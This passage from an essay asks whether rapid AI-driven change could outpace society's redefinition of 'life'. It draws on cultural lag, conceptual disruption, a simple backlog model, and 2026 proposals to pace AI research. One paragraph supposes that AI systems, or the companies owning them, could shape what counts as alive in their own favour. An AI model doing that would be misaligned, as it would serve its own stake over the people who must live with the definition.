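Seven cases are too few to give a reliable average, and people noticed all but Idaho's because they led to a new standard. The sample leaves out categories that nobody has fixed. Scientists identified the first virus in the 1890s, and biologists still divide almost evenly on whether viruses are alive. Measured the same way, that lag is already more than 125 years. The question has stayed open mainly because doctors can treat infections and regulators can control dangerous viruses without answering it, so it is a poor guide to how people would handle a more urgent one.

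The problem also arrived in much the same way each time. Difficult cases came a few at a time, and the old category still worked for nearly everything else. Doctors still pronounce the vast majority of deaths by the heart and lungs, as they did before ventilators. The people on the committees, courts and legislatures always worked at an ordinary human pace, and other people were developing the technology at roughly the same pace.

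## Whether fast change can outrun redefinition

AI could speed up inventors without speeding up committees and parliaments. The median lag in the cases above was six and a half years. That is tolerable when a category meets one hard case in a generation, but would be much less so if hard cases arrived every month. People worried about this mismatch long before AI. Their theories explain fairly well why societies adjust late, but give less support to the idea that a society could fall too far behind to keep defining its terms.

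### Why institutions lag behind inventions

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn named the problem cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws and customs by which people adapt to it. Material culture usually changes first, so people live for a while under rules that suited the old machines. Ogburn's most detailed case was compensation for industrial accidents, where the law took years to catch up. *Social Change*, a review of his theory, describes a broader case, in which families moved from farming to industry and the resulting problems lasted until governments introduced compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws.

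Ogburn expected lags to pile up. Inventors combine existing inventions, so a larger stock of them produces new ones faster, whereas religion and family organisation don't accumulate in this way. He also argued that an institution is hard to change when it is tied to others. Factory work, for instance, put pressure on women's position, but that position also depended on family life, which had changed less. A legislature that redefined life because of robots would have to consider how the new wording affected the law on embryos, as Tennessee's legislature found.

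Critics called the concept of cultural lag subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that it stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. The criticism also applies to the lags measured above. Someone who believes that an embryo is a person from fertilisation would not agree that Britain caught up with IVF in 1990. Those figures show how long people took to adopt a standard, which could have been a bad one.

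David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a related dilemma in 1980. People can still change a technology early on, when they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it. For example, a company might sell a million household robots that can repair and copy themselves. By the time anyone knows whether the robots behave much like living things, their owners and the banks that financed the purchases will want the robots to remain property.

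A definition is usually easier to change than a technology, since nobody has to rebuild anything. But it becomes harder to change once people rely on it, as transplant programmes do on the legal definition of death. Collingridge's remedy was to keep mistakes easy to correct. The encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* describes this as "Intelligent Trial and Error", which involves decentralised decisions and flexible technology. The European Commission can change its computing threshold for AI models without a new act, which follows the same principle.

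Legal scholars, notably Gary Marchant, call the growing gap between technology and law the pacing problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently made a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison is fair for most legislation, but laws written in general terms can cover things that didn't exist when they were passed, so a slow legislature doesn't always leave new technology without a legal category.

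### What technology does to concepts

Philosophers have studied what happens to a concept during the lag. In a 2022 paper, Guido Löhr defined conceptual disruption as a challenge to the way people classify things that leaves them uncertain when a word applies. Hopster and Löhr (2023) distinguish three forms in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*. In a conceptual gap, no existing concept fits the new thing. In an overlap, several concepts fit and compete. In a misalignment, people apply a concept easily but with bad results, as when calling a chatbot an agent shifts blame away from the company that built it.

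Hopster and colleagues (2023) note in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* that social robots are an example of overlap, because people perceive them as alive in some sense while knowing that they aren't. They add that how disruptive this is depends on the concepts people start with. A community that already attributes agency to artefacts would find such a robot less disruptive, so there may be no single moment when society as a whole can no longer define "life".

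Marchiori and Scharp (2024), in *What is conceptual disruption?*, object to defining disruption by uncertainty. When astronomers needed a word for planets around other stars, they knew these were not planets in the old sense, which required orbiting the sun, so they added the word "exoplanet". Conversely, in 2011 physicists were uncertain whether some neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but a badly attached cable had caused the anomalous measurement and no concept needed repair. Marchiori and Scharp instead define disruption as an interruption in the normal working of a concept or group of concepts.

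They also consider conflicts between concepts more severe than gaps. The ventilator caused a conflict because a patient who could not breathe unaided seemed dead by that sign but alive by the heartbeat. People can often fill a gap with a new word, but they have to give something up to resolve a conflict. A being unlike anything on Earth might therefore cause less trouble than a machine that meets half the usual criteria for life.

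One disruption can also lead to others. If robots blur the concept of a person, they may blur agency next, and then responsibility. In *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), Löhr argues that the important changes are in the inferences people can draw from one concept to another. Most people infer that a living thing can die and that killing it is irreversible. Those inferences could fail for a robot that its owner could restore from a backup, even if biologists agreed that the robot was alive.

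This suggests a more plausible version of the claim that life will stop being definable. The word "life" could keep a precise definition but become less informative than it used to be. That would be inconvenient, because people would need additional terms, perhaps one for things that can be switched off and restored.

Conceptual engineering is the deliberate revision of concepts. According to van de Poel (2025), its aims include improving, inventing and discarding concepts, and repairing those that technology has disrupted. Hopster and Löhr think repair is the usual aim when technology prompts the revision. The concept of brain death, for instance, restored the distinction between living and dead, which had worked well before ventilators. Repair can also begin before technology disrupts a concept. Philosophers already debate whether a person and a robot could love each other, although few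 people yet need an answer.

Hopster and colleagues, using Pluto as their example, describe three stages: a discovery challenges a concept, people decide what to do about it, and then they have to get others to adopt the result. The last stage is often the hardest. Dror, in *What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?*, complains that philosophers who want to reform concepts for the sake of justice often have no plausible account of how the reform would happen. Most proposed definitions of life also lack such an account, so a philosopher can write one quickly without changing what hospitals and courts do.

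### A simple model of the backlog

A small model, offered purely as an illustration, shows when fixed lags become a serious problem. Suppose the total number of borderline kinds ever produced doubles every d years, and that people settle each kind L years after it appears. The kinds they have settled by now are those that existed L years ago, which is 2^(−L/d) of today's total. The unsettled share is therefore

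1 − 2^(−L/d)

If the lag L is 20 years and the doubling time d is 10 years, 75 percent of the kinds are unsettled. If L falls to one year and d stays at 10, the share is only 7 percent. If both are one year, it is 50 percent. The share depends on the ratio of L to d, not on the absolute speed of change. A society with a one-year lag and ten-year doublings has the same unsettled share as one with a five-week lag and one-year doublings.

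With the historical median lag of six and a half years, 36 percent of borderline kinds would be unsettled if the number of kinds doubled every decade, and 99 percent if it doubled every year. Both shares would stay constant for as long as the growth continued. With yearly doubling, people would still settle each kind after six and a half years, but so many new ones would have appeared by then that nearly all kinds would be unsettled. This is the strongest case for the second reading of the original claim, on which society has no accepted standard for an indefinite period.

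Hyperbolic growth makes the problem worse. If the total grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, then a lag of L leaves an unsettled share of L/(T − t + L). With a fixed lag, however short, that share approaches 100 percent as t approaches T. But if the lag shrinks in proportion to the time left, the share stays constant.

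| Time left before T | Unsettled, lag fixed at five years | Unsettled, lag always a quarter of the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20% | 20% |
| 5 years | 50% | 20% |
| 1 year | 83% | 20% |
| 1 month | 98% | 20% |

To keep the share at 20 percent, people would have to settle cases within three months with a year left, and within about a week with a month left. No legislature works that fast for long. The formula would also have to break down before T, like von Foerster's population curve.

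Assuming a fixed lag is optimistic in one respect, because it means committees can handle any number of cases at once. Suppose instead that there are 100 kinds at the start, all settled, that the total doubles every ten years, and that society can settle at most ten a year. Society keeps up for about five years, but roughly 80 percent of kinds are unsettled after 50 years and 99 percent after 100. So if people decide cases one at a time, even fairly slow exponential growth in the number of kinds eventually outpaces them.

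However, these percentages cover only borderline kinds. Even if the unsettled share reached 100 percent, the old criteria would still work for clear cases such as dogs and oaks.

### One rule for many cases

People usually settle many cases with one rule. When astronomers voted on the definition of a planet in 2006, they expected to find hundreds or even thousands more objects like Pluto. The new definition, together with the category of dwarf planet, already covered most of them. Similarly, if a biologist decides that a self-maintaining machine without cells can be alive, the decision covers the next ten thousand designs of that sort. The backlog of undecided cases therefore depends on how many new kinds raise a question that existing rules can't answer, and that number may grow much more slowly than the number of kinds.

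General rules can become outdated, as the ISSCR's distinction between embryo models did after four years. It may therefore be better to compare how long a rule lasts with how long people take to replace it. Suppose a rule takes two years to write and works for four. If people start on the replacement only when the old rule fails, they lack a working rule a third of the time. If they start two years earlier, they always have one. If each rule worked for only six months, people who waited would lack one 80 percent of the time, and starting early enough would mean predicting cases nobody had seen.

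Change could outrun redefinition if it kept producing new kinds of difficulty, rather than more examples of the same kind. The history of definitions of life suggests that new kinds are fairly uncommon. For decades, most of the standard objections have come from viruses, mules, fire and self-copying programs, and many newer cases repeat them. A self-copying machine would raise much the same questions as Ray's Tierra programs, but more urgently.

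### Whether faster AI produces more borderline life

Making AI research ten times faster would not necessarily make borderline living things appear ten times faster, though the argument from speed usually assumes it would. AI's recent results in mathematics were a remarkable advance, but they produced no new borderline living things for biologists to classify. Better algorithms can help people design organisms, but someone still has to grow the cells, and faster AI research doesn't make cells divide faster. The delays that affect chip factory construction would probably affect new organisms and robots too.

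Software could appear much faster. A developer can run a million copies of an AI system within hours, but together they may add only one new kind of thing to classify. A program that evolved into many different forms would be harder to classify, especially if the forms competed for computing power as organisms compete for food. Anyone who requires living things to be chemical could immediately say that none of these forms is alive. For others, the number of difficult cases could rise quickly.

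In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin expects many kinds of hybrids within a decade or two, including people with implants that change how they think and robots that contain human cells. But a person with a brain implant is obviously alive, and the questions such a person might raise, about identity or fairness in exams, don't depend on a definition of life. The robots are more relevant to that definition, at least if their cells do something the machine needs. Levin also holds that "life" and "machine" were never crisp categories, which makes it odd to blame future technology for blurring them.

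### Who would write the definitions

AI could also shorten the lag by comparing a draft definition with thousands of cases and finding contradictions between laws before legislators voted. This would help most with drafting, which has seldom been the slow part. If AI had done the Warnock committee's two years of work in an afternoon, Britain would still have needed about ten years to go from the first IVF birth to an act of Parliament. AI might save more time by spotting hard cases earlier.

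People spend the remaining time disagreeing and trying to persuade each other. They can do this faster when they have to, but some delay is useful because it gives opponents a chance to object, as it did with the 1985 bill to ban British embryo research.

If AI systems took over defining life entirely, the lag could shrink along with the time between inventions. They would then resemble the insiders in Hutter's software society, for whom nothing seems to speed up. Humans might receive a new definition every week and understand few of them. A definition can work without being widely understood, since most people already accept a doctor's declaration of brain death without knowing the tests. But people can ask doctors to explain their decisions, and legislatures can change the law doctors apply.

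Delegating the decision also creates a conflict of interest. Hopster and Löhr expect that if the robot industry decided what love means, it would favour a definition based on behaviour, which would help it sell companions. AI systems, or the companies that own them, might have a similar stake in what counts as alive. Such a definition could sort every case, closing what Hopster and Löhr call a gap, and still be wrong by the standards of the people who have to live with it, which they call a misalignment.

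### Blurred and missing intermediates

A gradual transition gives people more time to redefine "life", but it can also make the boundary harder to draw. Suppose we scored everything from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a familiar organism, and all machines scored below 10 and all organisms above 80. Any dividing line between 10 and 80 would classify everything the same way, so nobody would need to argue about its exact position. If engineers then spent 30 years building things that scored 20, 35, 50 and 65, the position of the line would determine which of them counted as alive.

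Some familiar distinctions are clear only because the intermediates are missing. Humans and chimpanzees are easy to tell apart partly because every form between them and their common ancestor has died out. A single human develops without such gaps. Levin points out that an egg cell grows into a person with no obvious point at which the mind begins. Britain drew a usable line through an equally gradual process when it set a 14-day limit on embryo research.

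An abrupt transition could leave the gap open. If engineers went straight from ordinary robots to self-sustaining machines that scored 90, people would have little time to respond but would face a simpler choice. They could classify the machines as living or give them a category of their own, as astronomers did with exoplanets. An abrupt singularity would therefore not necessarily be worse for definitions than a gradual one.

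This applies only to a transition that skips the intermediate stages. A fast transition might still produce every intermediate within a month, blurring the boundary without giving people time to think about it. The blur might not last, because developers routinely retire old AI models, and if they also discarded the intermediate machines, the boundary would become clear again. People would find it hardest to draw a line if rapid change left a large, permanent population of intermediates.

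New things might also differ from organisms in ways that a single scale can't show. An AI system could score high on responding to its environment and near zero on metabolism. Intermediate cases then wouldn't form a smooth path from machine to organism, and people would have to decide which differences mattered for their purpose.

### A late definition can still work

People can apply a standard to cases that arose before anyone adopted it, as the courts did with Bruce Tucker's death and the cloned embryos. Even if the backlog reached 99 percent, people could classify the things in it later. Marchiori and Scharp make the same distinction in general terms, separating a disruption, which interrupts the use of a concept, from the change in the concept that may follow.

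Redefining life too late can still allow serious harm. If researchers destroyed a million beings and later concluded that these had been alive and able to suffer, it would be too late to undo the wrong. This is a reason to adopt temporary rules before the theory is settled. For example, a laboratory could treat every self-maintaining system as if it were alive until a committee had examined it. Such a rule would apply to new systems with almost no delay. It would be burdensome if it covered too much, and people who profited from an exemption would press for one, but laboratories could follow it despite Machery's doubts about defining the folk concept of life.

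Therefore, even if technology changes too fast for definitions of "life" to keep up, it does not follow that "life" is undefinable. A narrower worry remains, that people will make important and perhaps irreversible decisions before the definitions catch up. Someone who shares that worry might try to speed up redefinition or slow the technology down.

### Buying time

Interest in slowing AI grew in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They argue that society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

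Amodei (2026) made his most concrete proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he outlines includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also bar a company that develops a much more capable model from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day waiting period. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

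The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Its forecasters think that without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to take over AI research from humans in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays from the group's model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
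|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Research continues in the meantime, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

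In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain an extra year or two. Both analyses rely on one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain.

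A delay of 126 days is less than a third of the 13 months astronomers took to settle Pluto's status, the fastest redefinition with a measured lag. It would be long enough for an emergency ban, and perhaps for a committee to finish a report it had already begun. In the illustrative model with a fixed five-year lag and one year left, an extra 126 days lowers the unsettled share from 83 to 79 percent.

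Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes a far longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Twelve extra years would lower the share in the same example to 28 percent, and would have been enough for most of the redefinitions described earlier. Lifland argues that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. It is uncertain whether China would agree, and the extra years would help with definitions only if people used the time to write them.

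Governments could also slow the difficult cases, as Britain did when it banned implanting cloned embryos. A similar ban on releasing self-copying machines outside laboratories would give people time to decide how to classify those machines, even if AI research continued at full speed. A ban on self-copying software would be much harder to enforce, because anyone with a suitable computer can make a copy.
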